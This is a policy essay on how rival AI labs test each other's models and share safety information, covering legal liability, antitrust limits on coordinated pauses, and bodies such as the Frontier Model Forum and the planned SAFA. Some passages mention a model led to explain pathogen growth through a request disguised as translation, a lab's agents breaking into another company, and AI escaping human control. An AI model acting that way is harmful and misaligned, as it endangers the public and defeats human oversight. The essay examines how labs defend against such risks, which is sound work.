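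Refusing tests has legal risks too. *Operational Agency* argues that a developer's failure to rigorously attack its own model to find weaknesses would be strong evidence that it didn't take proper care. A lab also can't excuse itself by saying that its competitors do no better. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites a 1932 case about tugboats, in which the court judged the owners by what was reasonable rather than by what was common. The paper concludes from its case studies that transparency reduces liability for responsible developers. A lab that investigates a warning and records why it fixed or dismissed the problem has evidence of care that an untested lab lacks.

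Labs can try to keep test results out of court through attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to get legal advice. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that a software company didn't have to hand over data from tests for bias in its hiring tools. The company's lawyers had directed the tests to give legal advice, and only people who needed the data for that purpose could see it. Favro, in *AI Governance*, contrasts this with a case involving OpenAI, in which the court treated a spreadsheet of prompts and answers as an ordinary business document. Most courts ask whether a document's main purpose was legal or commercial. IAPP's *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* cautions that privilege isn't guaranteed.

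Mutual testing fits these rules badly because its main purpose is to make models safer and the results necessarily go to another company. A plaintiff could also demand the rival's copy. If the labs published their findings, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, those findings would no longer be confidential.

Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm even if it was careful. A lab would gain much less by avoiding a warning because ignorance would no longer be a defense, though knowing about the danger might still increase the damages. Kahn (2026) reports in *Strict liability is gaining traction* that the idea is gaining support, but it could also restrict open-source AI and might not work. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests more modest changes, including mandatory disclosure and an easy way to report incidents anonymously.

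Fear of liability probably does hinder mutual testing, but less than Musk's remark implies. Labs already have many documents about their models' dangers, including their own test results and METR's reports. Another warning matters most when it describes a serious fault the developer didn't know about, which is also when the test is most valuable. Abuse may be harder to prevent. A competitor could send a long list of weak warnings, knowing that one might resemble a later accident. A testing agreement could discourage this by requiring the tester to supply transcripts and show that the fault can be reproduced.

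### What each remedy would cost

A ban on keeping data, like the one in the draft agreement of 2026, would hinder distillation, but it would also make doubtful scores harder to recheck and prevent testers from comparing the answers with those of the next model. The model's owner would have to trust that the tester deleted everything, and the tester's staff would still remember what they learned. Deleting records could also cause legal trouble, because American courts can penalize a company that destroys evidence when it expects a lawsuit. The labs could set a deletion deadline of perhaps 90 days and have a neutral organization keep a sealed copy in case of a dispute.

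Query limits reduce how much material a rival can collect, but they also make rare faults harder to find. If a fault appears in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent tests is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, a tester needs about 3/*p* tests. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations takes about 3,000 tests, which is 2% of the number of exchanges in DeepSeek's alleged campaign. One that occurs once in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests, twice as many as the exchanges in that campaign.

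With a limit of 10,000 queries, testers could therefore test well for fairly common faults but would learn little about very rare ones. Rare faults matter because a popular model may have millions of conversations a day. Testers can sometimes find them with fewer queries by creating situations that make them more likely, as Anthropic's automated auditor is meant to do. But the results are then less useful for estimating how often the faults happen in normal use.

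李 reported Musk's idea of auditing the test logs. It is fairly convincing for large copying campaigns, which send huge numbers of similar prompts about a few skills. A small amount of copying hidden among thousands of legitimate tests would be much harder to spot.

The owner could also run the tests itself and send back only the scores. The tester would then get almost nothing to train on, and the owner could test an unreleased model without sharing it. But the tester would have to hand over its test questions, which the owner could use to train the model to pass. The tester would also have to trust the owner to use the right model and settings and to report every result.

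This arrangement works much better for fixed lists of questions than for improvised conversations. Anthropic's auditor was a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4. To let OpenAI run the whole audit on its own computers, Anthropic would have had to give its competitor that model's weights. If the auditor stayed on Anthropic's servers, OpenAI's model would have to send its answers there, and Anthropic could collect them.

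A neutral tester such as METR has no competing model to train, which removes the direct conflict. It can also see reasoning text and internal data that no lab would show a rival. But its staff might still leave to join a competitor, and its written findings can be used against a lab in court, just as a rival's can. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on labs for access and for free use of their models, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them.

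A safe harbour in the contract could reduce that dependence, and Brundage and colleagues point out that labs can offer one without waiting for legislation.

Neutral testers may lack some of a rival lab's equipment and experience, but rivals could contribute by writing tests for METR or a government institute to run. The neutral tester would report any faults to the model's owner and withhold the transcripts from the lab that wrote the test. That lab then couldn't reread the model's answers to find grading mistakes, so the neutral tester would need enough staff to check the grading itself.

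## Antitrust limits on agreements between labs

Two labs can negotiate about leaks, liability and terms of service, but they can't agree to set aside antitrust law, which protects customers from harmful agreements between competitors. In September 2026 Dario Amodei asked the American government to waive it for some safety discussions. OpenAI replied that labs could start work without a waiver. Both positions are defensible because the law treats comparing test results very differently from agreeing to delay products.

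### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains someone, so courts apply the law only to agreements that restrain competition unreasonably.

Some agreements are illegal *per se*, meaning a court condemns them without examining their effects. Felstead lists agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output. These so rarely help customers that courts don't consider justifications for them. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing their benefits to competition against their harm.

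If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to charge at least $30 a month for their chatbots and spend the extra money on safety research, the agreement would be illegal per se, however well they spent the money. If they agreed to test each other's models instead, a court would ask whether they had enough market power to harm customers and whether the testing had done so. It would then consider whether the testing had improved their products and whether a less restrictive agreement would have worked just as well.

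Even under the rule of reason, labs can't defend an agreement just by arguing that competition is dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had barred its members from bidding against each other on price because, it said, low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because it rested on the idea that competition itself was harmful. The main argument for slowing AI development together is very similar: competition pushes labs to neglect safety, so they should compete less. A lab would probably do better to argue that a joint project makes its products safer, since safety is part of what customers pay for.

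The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce federal antitrust law, and the department can also bring criminal charges. State attorneys general and private customers can sue too, and a customer who wins normally receives three times the damages. So labs still face some legal risk even if an enforcement agency approves of their project.

### Which forms of cooperation are riskiest

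The table ranks forms of cooperation from least to most risky. It draws on Felstead and on a law firm's analysis published by Mondaq, but neither gives a full ranking, so the order is partly inferred.

| Cooperation | Legal risk | What would increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing technical threats, such as new jailbreaks | Low | Adding information about customers or product plans |
| Reporting accidents or testing released models | Low | Using the results to coordinate launches |
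| Testing pre-release models | Moderate | Letting product staff learn a rival's launch date or new features |
| Setting common safety standards | Moderate | Writing them so that smaller rivals can't comply |
| Agreeing on release dates or the pace of development | High, and possibly illegal per se | Leaving out any objective test or time limit |
| Agreeing on prices or dividing up customers | Illegal per se | |

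Technical threats are the safest subject for labs to share information about, because there is a close precedent. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could share information about cyberattacks, such as malware signatures, with little antitrust risk if they designed the exchange properly. According to Mondaq, the statement is much less useful for questions about release timing or the pace of development.

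Antitrust officials pay attention even to this kind of sharing. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. When a reporter asked the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, about this in April 2026, he declined to discuss the case but said the department monitored such things, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

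Mutual testing of released models should also be fairly safe legally. Felstead thinks it is unlikely to raise serious concerns and that a court would probably uphold it. Testing pre-release models is riskier, because a competitor could infer commercially sensitive information from them, such as when the next product will launch. Companies often handle such problems with a "clean team", a group of employees who see the sensitive information but have no part in pricing or product decisions. A clean team of safety researchers would also reduce the risk of leaks.

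Common standards are mostly lawful, but companies can use them to exclude competitors. aicentral, in *The "Safety" Cartel*, points out that a lab that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when rivals can launch their models. Companies in other industries have abused safety standards. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had recruited new members to a fire-safety association and had them vote to keep plastic conduit out of its widely used code. The Supreme Court held that these companies had no immunity from antitrust law.

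### Four ways to pause together

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes four versions of a scheme in which, when one lab's model fails a test, the other labs pause too. Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each. To compare them, suppose Lab A discovers that its new model can help someone build a biological weapon, and Lab B is developing a similar model.

In the voluntary version, Lab A stops work and announces why. Lab B then faces public pressure and decides to stop too. This carries little antitrust risk because the labs have not made an agreement.

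In the second version, the labs have signed a contract under which a third party tests their models, each lab tells the other about any failure, and both then pause. Felstead sees considerable risk here because two competitors have agreed to limit what they develop and sell. A court could treat the contract as a restriction on output and condemn it per se.

In the third version, Lab A and Lab B each sign a contract with a shared auditor, not with each other. But Lab B promises to stop if the auditor reports that Lab A's model has failed, so a failure at one lab still keeps the other's product off the market. Felstead thinks a court might see this as coordination between the labs. Courts can infer an agreement between competitors from separate contracts with a go-between, especially if each company signed because it knew the others would. An independent auditor and objective tests would at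 least help the labs argue for the rule of reason.

In the fourth version, the law requires Lab B to stop. Obeying such a law wouldn't violate the Sherman Act.

Lab B's customers could wait equally long for its new model in all four cases. The agreement changes the legal answer because it changes the risk Lab B takes. A lab that pauses alone may lose customers to a competitor that continues, so it has a strong reason to pause only when it thinks the danger is serious. A contract removes much of the risk of losing customers, which makes it attractive to a safety-minded lab but also suspect under antitrust law.

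Labs can lawfully respond to each other's behavior without an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court confirmed that companies don't break section 1 of the Sherman Act merely by acting alike. The mutual restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model doesn't require a contract, but each firm must be able to see what the other is doing. Two labs that privately showed each other their unreleased models for this purpose might be sharing information illegally. Public reports by independent evaluators would be a legally safer way for labs to learn about each other's progress.

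OpenAI's charter promises that if a careful, "value-aligned" project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but Felstead notes that the other project would presumably have to consent to OpenAI's help. Keeping the promise might therefore result in an agreement between competitors to restrict output.

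Labs could argue that courts should judge even an agreed pause under the rule of reason. In 1984, the Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule to college football's limits on television broadcasts, because sports teams have to agree on some rules to compete at all. The Court still found the limits illegal. Labs would struggle to make the same argument, since they have sold models for years without agreeing to pause. A better argument might be that courts have almost no experience with pauses triggered by dangerous test results, so they have little basis for assuming such pauses harm customers.

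European Union law is somewhat more flexible. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but it exempts those that promote technical progress and share the benefits with consumers, as long as the restrictions are necessary and enough competition remains. In principle any agreement can qualify, though one that limits output rarely does. A 2023 regulation also exempts many joint research projects in advance, but competitors qualify only if their combined market share is 25% or less. Two leading labs might exceed that limit and have to justify their project individually.

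### The request for a waiver

Amodei's September essay called for a coordinated slowdown and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that labs didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation to start giving the public more confidence in their safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, likened the company's safety work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind to cooperation between airlines.

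OpenAI and Amodei disagree less than they appear to. Labs can run tests and share information about threats under existing law, as OpenAI's answer implies, but Amodei's plan also included limits on the pace of progress, which are much harder to defend in court. The scope of the request became less clear that autumn, when Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described AI companies as seeking a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

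Antitrust officials from both parties were skeptical of an exemption for AI labs. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC under Trump, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". He worried that new rules would keep smaller competitors out while an exemption let the largest labs stop competing with each other. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, wrote that existing laws already covered dangerous products and had no exemption for AI. Jonathan Kanter, Biden's antitrust chief at the Justice Department, said that labs didn't need to coordinate to make their products safe, and that genuine safety work needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work".

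Stanley Woodward, who now heads the department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. On 17 September he said that the department was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance to cover AI, and that any frontier lab with a concern would get a meeting. No lab had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

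### The subscribers' lawsuit

The next day, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all publicly supported Amodei's essay on the day he published it.

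Huamani (2026), in a longer version of the same Associated Press story, reports that the plaintiffs also cite the July statement signed by staff at several labs. The plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", not to a company slowing down by itself.

This follows the usual legal distinction, but the plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement. *Twombly* requires a complaint to contain facts that suggest an agreement, and three executives' public support for a rival's essay may not be enough. The executives' answers also differed, and Musk doubted that research would slow.

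To recover damages, the plaintiffs must also show that the agreement harmed them, even though an agreement can violate section 1 without being carried out. By early December the labs had announced no joint slowdown, and OpenAI had released a new model in November. No ruling in the case had been reported.

Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation, because a company may have to pay lawyers, hand over internal messages and answer questions under oath before it wins. These plaintiffs sued six days after Amodei's essay, without evidence of a signed agreement. But their suit is about the pace of development, so it provides little evidence that customers would sue over mutual testing, which OpenAI and Anthropic carried out in 2025 without any known antitrust claim.

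### Guidance and the defense bill

The government could reduce the uncertainty by explaining how it would apply existing law. The Justice Department and the FTC published general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024. In February 2026 they began to consider a replacement, and the Justice Department's announcement quoted Ferguson as saying that the withdrawal had left millions of businesses "in the dark". So he favored clearer guidance even though he opposed an exemption. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and there was no report of a final version by early December.

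The old guidelines would probably not have protected the largest labs anyway. Their "safety zones" covered collaborations with no more than 20% of a market, or research projects with at least three independent rivals doing comparable work. Felstead doubts that frontier labs would qualify.

Labs can already use two legal tools. The first is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. Felstead suggests that labs may have avoided asking for one because the department can decline to answer, which would leave them more worried. A favorable letter also describes only the department's current intentions and doesn't stop private lawsuits.

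The other tool is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to judge joint research contracts under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government can also limit private plaintiffs to their actual losses, instead of the usual triple damages. Felstead thinks the law would probably cover joint work on methods for attacking models to find weaknesses. It wouldn't cover an agreed pause, because it excludes agreements that restrict the sale of products.

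In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed a new antitrust exemption as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The text in the Congressional Record of 13 July would let companies exchange information or assistance in good faith about certain severe risks. These include theft of models by hostile states and AI that helps build biological or cyber weapons, disrupts critical infrastructure or escapes human control. Companies could also coordinate delays in training or releasing AI if they first notified the Attorney General in writing, but they wouldn't need the Attorney General's approval.

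Both kinds of cooperation come with conditions. A company that is sued would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to reduce one of the listed risks. It would also need internal controls to limit other uses of what it learned. A separate bill with the same purpose would keep price-fixing, market division and boycotts illegal, according to Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026). PolicyRisk's *S5105*, a summary of that bill, adds that the Attorney General could still ask a court to stop a project.

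The exemption would cover only part of what OpenAI and Anthropic tested in 2025. Tests of whether a model evades human oversight would probably qualify, but tests for flattery or invented facts probably wouldn't. Ordinary antitrust law would still apply to those, but it would likely allow them. The proposal would matter most for agreed delays, since existing law gives them almost no protection.

It is unclear whether Congress will pass an AI antitrust exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill at one point earlier in the year. As of early December, there was no confirmation that the final bill would include it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes Congress as still debating the bill's contents. Democrats will take control of both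 houses in January, and supporters would have to reintroduce any proposal that hasn't passed by then.

Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, preferred agency guidance to an antitrust exemption. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, gives their answers without names or vote totals, so it shows the range of opinion better than how common each view was. One expert feared that Congress would write rules that technology would soon make obsolete, whereas agencies can change their guidance more easily. Another warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. A third wanted the government to regulate frontier AI directly, so that labs would not need agreements among themselves.

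### Does antitrust law prevent cooperation?

An article in Lawfare calls the antitrust rule against restricting output a key barrier to safety coordination. This is convincing for agreed pauses, because a contract to delay new models could be illegal per se, and no responsible lawyer would advise a lab to ignore that risk.

The claim is much weaker for mutual testing. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models about six months after the government withdrew its collaboration guidelines, when there was especially little official guidance. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic later shared information about distillation and then held broader safety talks, both without an antitrust exemption. No one has reported that antitrust concerns ended the draft testing agreement of early 2026.

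Legal uncertainty could still have prevented projects that outsiders never heard about. Felstead argues that labs avoid deeper cooperation because they fear investigations and damage to their reputations, but doesn't identify a project that a lab abandoned for this reason. In 2024, two years before Amodei requested a waiver, Anthropic asked regulators to clarify what kinds of safety coordination the law permits. That makes it less likely that the company invented the problem in 2026 to excuse its lack of cooperation.

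Critics suspect that the labs want an antitrust exemption for commercial advantage. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. A joint slowdown could benefit the leading labs by letting them spend less on computing while keeping their positions. But they could lose their lead if a competitor such as Meta or a Chinese lab didn't slow down too. The suspicion is therefore strongest when companies want both an exemption and rules that bind everyone else, the combination Ferguson criticized.

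The labs also seem to have made little use of existing procedures. Felstead knew of no lab that had requested a business review by late 2025, and none had asked Woodward for a meeting by mid-September 2026. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Two labs could ask the Justice Department to review a contract for testing each other's pre-release models, with a clean team and no promise to delay a launch. If the department objected, the labs would have much better evidence that antitrust law is the obstacle.

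## Where rival labs do cooperate

Antitrust law mostly allows rivals to warn each other about technical dangers, and the labs' longest-running cooperation consists mainly of such warnings. Six companies have exchanged information about attacks on their models since 2025. In 2026, some labs also worked together against copying, issued a joint statement about weak encryption, planned a standards body and signed a safety accord at the White House. In most of these cases, outsiders can check very little of what the labs shared.

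### The Frontier Model Forum

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum's executive director named the same six members in testimony to Congress in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026). SpaceXAI, Nvidia and the Chinese labs were not among them.

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a track record of safety and intends to contribute, according to the Forum's *Annual Report* (2025). The safety requirement gives members some assurance about who receives their warnings, but it also gives the Forum a reason to keep out careless labs, which may need those warnings most.

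In March 2025, all the members signed an agreement to share information with each other. The Forum had spent about a year working out its scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information:

- *Vulnerabilities* are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as a new jailbreak or a way to corrupt training data.
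- *Threats* are attempts to manipulate models or get unauthorized access to them, including who is behind an attack and how it works.
- *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to build biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Sharing is voluntary, and only members receive the information. The Forum describes the scope as narrow and aimed at risks to national security and public safety.

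Suppose Anthropic's testers discover that Claude will explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen if a user disguises the question as a translation exercise. They could send the prompts through the Forum to Google, which would try them on Gemini and block them if they worked. The warning wouldn't teach Google how to build a more capable model, and Anthropic would reveal only a weakness that it presumably wants to fix anyway. The Forum did something similar before the agreement, when it helped notify researchers at other companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic had published.

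The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which are questions on subjects such as biology that someone could ask for harmless or harmful purposes. But the update gave no count of reports, didn't name the contributors and didn't describe any specific fault that a member had fixed because of a warning. Members don't have to share anything, so some may receive much more than they give.

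The full agreement isn't public either. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* noted that this makes it impossible to find out whether or how the Forum enforces it. The same commenter suggested that a lab's lawyers might approve sharing sensitive research with other labs more readily than publishing it, which is a reasonable argument for private channels. Some secrecy is also necessary because a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. The Forum could publish yearly totals for each category without creating that danger.

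It is unclear whether the agreement covers accidents. A lab can report a jailbreak without much embarrassment, since every lab's models have them. It has more to lose by reporting that its own agents broke into another company, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. The February update describes incident reporting as a separate channel that was still emerging. In May, more than a year after the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) was still calling for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage companies to share information. It suggested learning from cybersecurity, where sharing is more mature.

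### Joint action against distillation

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also use the Forum for their joint effort against Chinese distillation, which Bloomberg reported in April 2026. They exchange detection methods and information about violations of their terms of service there, according to a blog post titled *Frontier Model Forum*.

All three labs can gain from this. A company distilling several models may spread its requests over thousands of accounts at different labs, so that each lab sees only part of the campaign. If two labs compare what they have seen, they might notice the same prompts or payment details at both. Anthropic and OpenAI had each accused DeepSeek of distillation two months earlier, so they probably had evidence worth comparing.

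The exchange also requires some trust, because a lab that knows how its rival detects distillation could use that knowledge to copy the rival's model undetected. The labs apparently considered this risk smaller than the harm from being copied by others.

How much of this counts as safety cooperation is debatable, since the labs are also protecting their revenue. Fraudulent accounts could count as unauthorized access under the 2025 agreement, though the Forum intended it for dangers to the public. Information about suspicious accounts can also be information about customers, which is more sensitive under antitrust law than information about a jailbreak. No public evidence yet shows how many accounts the labs closed because of the exchange, or whether it reduced copying.

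### The cryptography statement

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at the two labs, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both promised to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

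Anthropic and OpenAI rarely issue joint communications because their chief executives are rivals, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (AFP, in Khaleej Times, 2026). Even in this case, their cooperation may have been limited. Both labs reported their cryptography findings to the American government and consulted it about what to disclose and when, but they did not say whether they had shown the findings to each other. They also withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

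The statement benefited the public by giving people who run vulnerable systems more reason to replace them quickly. Two independent discoveries suggest that other labs, including hostile ones, could find the same weaknesses.

The joint statement also served the companies' interests. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) asked both to suspend their cryptography research. In the statement, they argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A joint answer is probably harder for the government to dismiss than one company's, and neither lab had to worry that the other would agree to stricter limits and look more responsible.

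Outsiders can partly check whether the companies upgrade their own systems as promised, because anyone who connects to a public website can see which encryption it uses. They can't check internal systems this way, and without the methods they can't judge how serious the weaknesses are.

### Government testers

Government institutes let labs have their unreleased models tested without showing them to rivals. The main ones are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with CAISI in August 2024, when it had a different name. According to the newsletter Superintelligence, CAISI later announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Microsoft signed a similar but broader agreement with the British institute.

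CAISI has agreements with at least five competing developers. If its testers find a way around one model's safeguards, they can try it on the others and warn each company separately. They can also run the same test on every model, which is difficult for rivals that have to negotiate each exchange. However, the labs are cooperating with CAISI more than with each other, since a lab learns nothing about its competitors' models unless CAISI passes something on.

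It is hard to know how well this works. In a coalition letter on 9 September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) urged President Trump to publish the federal framework for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order of 2 June. ARI objected that the government was getting priority access to models through a confidential process. Some secrecy protects the labs' products and keeps attackers from learning about faults, but the government could safely publish the rules for how long a review lasts and what happens after a bad result.

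Some industry representatives also doubt that CAISI has enough resources or expertise to test frontier models thoroughly. They may be right, but they had an interest in finding the government's work inadequate because they were planning a private body that might do some of this testing itself.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Dario Amodei published his September essay on slowing down, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the labs hoped to launch the body by the end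 of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* summarizes its planned functions. SAFA would:

- support outside organizations that test models before release
- write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents
- define how labs should carry out their voluntary safety promises
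- set qualifications for independent auditors

These functions would address some gaps. If every lab reported accidents in the same format, for example, a third party could compare the reports and look for patterns. The Forum's 2025 agreement is about exchanging warnings, whereas SAFA would set rules for conduct.

The labs modeled SAFA on the brokerage industry's Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is supervised by a federal agency and can fine brokers or expel them from the industry. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that SAFA would have no government oversight and that its enforcement powers were still unclear. If a member could ignore a standard and keep selling its models, SAFA would have little beyond publicity to make it comply.

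Google, Anthropic and OpenAI originally wanted federal oversight. 李 (2026) reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report, that the White House had drafted an order for a public-private regulator. The plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new AI rules. The White House then told the three labs to find agreement within the industry before the government became more involved.

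Members of the working group also disagreed about whether SAFA should test models itself. Some wanted it to supplement the tests CAISI already runs, but the group hadn't decided how to divide the work. A private tester might hire specialists and buy equipment faster than a government institute. But it would depend on the companies it tested, so it might be more reluctant to publish a damaging result.

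Membership was undecided too. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. SAFA would set the benchmarks for deciding which models need evaluation.

The working group's candidates for chief executive included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under Biden. The group also considered Beth Barnes, who founded METR, as a scientific adviser. Barnes has relevant experience, but SAFA would set qualifications for auditors, possibly including METR, so it would need strict conflict-of-interest rules.

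Accounts differ on how far recruitment had gone. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reported that the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, while 李 wrote that they hadn't formally contacted everyone on the list. By early December, there was no reliable report that SAFA had launched.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence included labs outside the SAFA plan. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed it on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the accord isn't limited to systems more capable than people.

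The accord begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Each company should establish four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls to monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The controls should also stop models from hacking or otherwise entering technical systems in unintended ways.
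2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from the internal team and the auditor and make sure the company acts on them.

All four layers concern what happens inside each company, so a lab could complete them without showing another lab anything. The accord also doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two labs could both pass audits that measured different things.

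The part about cooperation is a promise to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". The Center for AI Safety thinks this could be the most important part if it works as the antitrust waiver that Amodei wanted. That seems optimistic, because a voluntary accord doesn't change the law or prevent customers from suing, though the government's endorsement may make officials less likely to object to the meetings.

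Trump called the agreement "morally binding", while Zuckerberg described it as a starting point for industry-wide standards, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The agreement creates no legal duties, though its text leaves open whether its measures could later become law. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but didn't sign.

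The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed to do:

| What each company promised | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | End of 2026 |
| Bring in an outside auditor | End of 2026 |
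| Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical controls | End of 2026 |
| Adopt basic in-house standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have a committee of independent directors check whether it is keeping to the accord | End of January 2027 |

The public will be able to see whether each company announces a plan on time, but may not be able to tell whether the plan is good. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The wording on the board meeting is also weaker than the rest. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA (2026), the companies "will aim to" hold it. Anthropic and OpenAI had already arranged for METR to evaluate them from inside, so hiring an auditor may require little more of them.

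The signatories also agreed to coordinate their work through the Frontier Model Forum and stressed the need for standards for auditing internal controls, according to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026). This gives the Forum a larger role than exchanging warnings. But SpaceXAI and Nvidia were not members as of June, and Amazon and Microsoft, which were members, hadn't signed the accord. The Forum had planned since February to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, so it may be able to include SpaceXAI without making it a member.

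A different group of ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November. They promised some independent testing, early warnings and ways to shut down systems that go wrong. Google and Meta had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak.

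### Do these bodies protect the leading labs?

A standards body can make AI safer and still put its founders' competitors at a disadvantage. 李 cites unnamed critics of SAFA who feared it would create a barrier to entry and leave open-source developers with little say over the standards. Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, who made the "moat-digging" remark, is also a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the accord's deadlines, so a leading skeptic now helps oversee the labs' cooperation.

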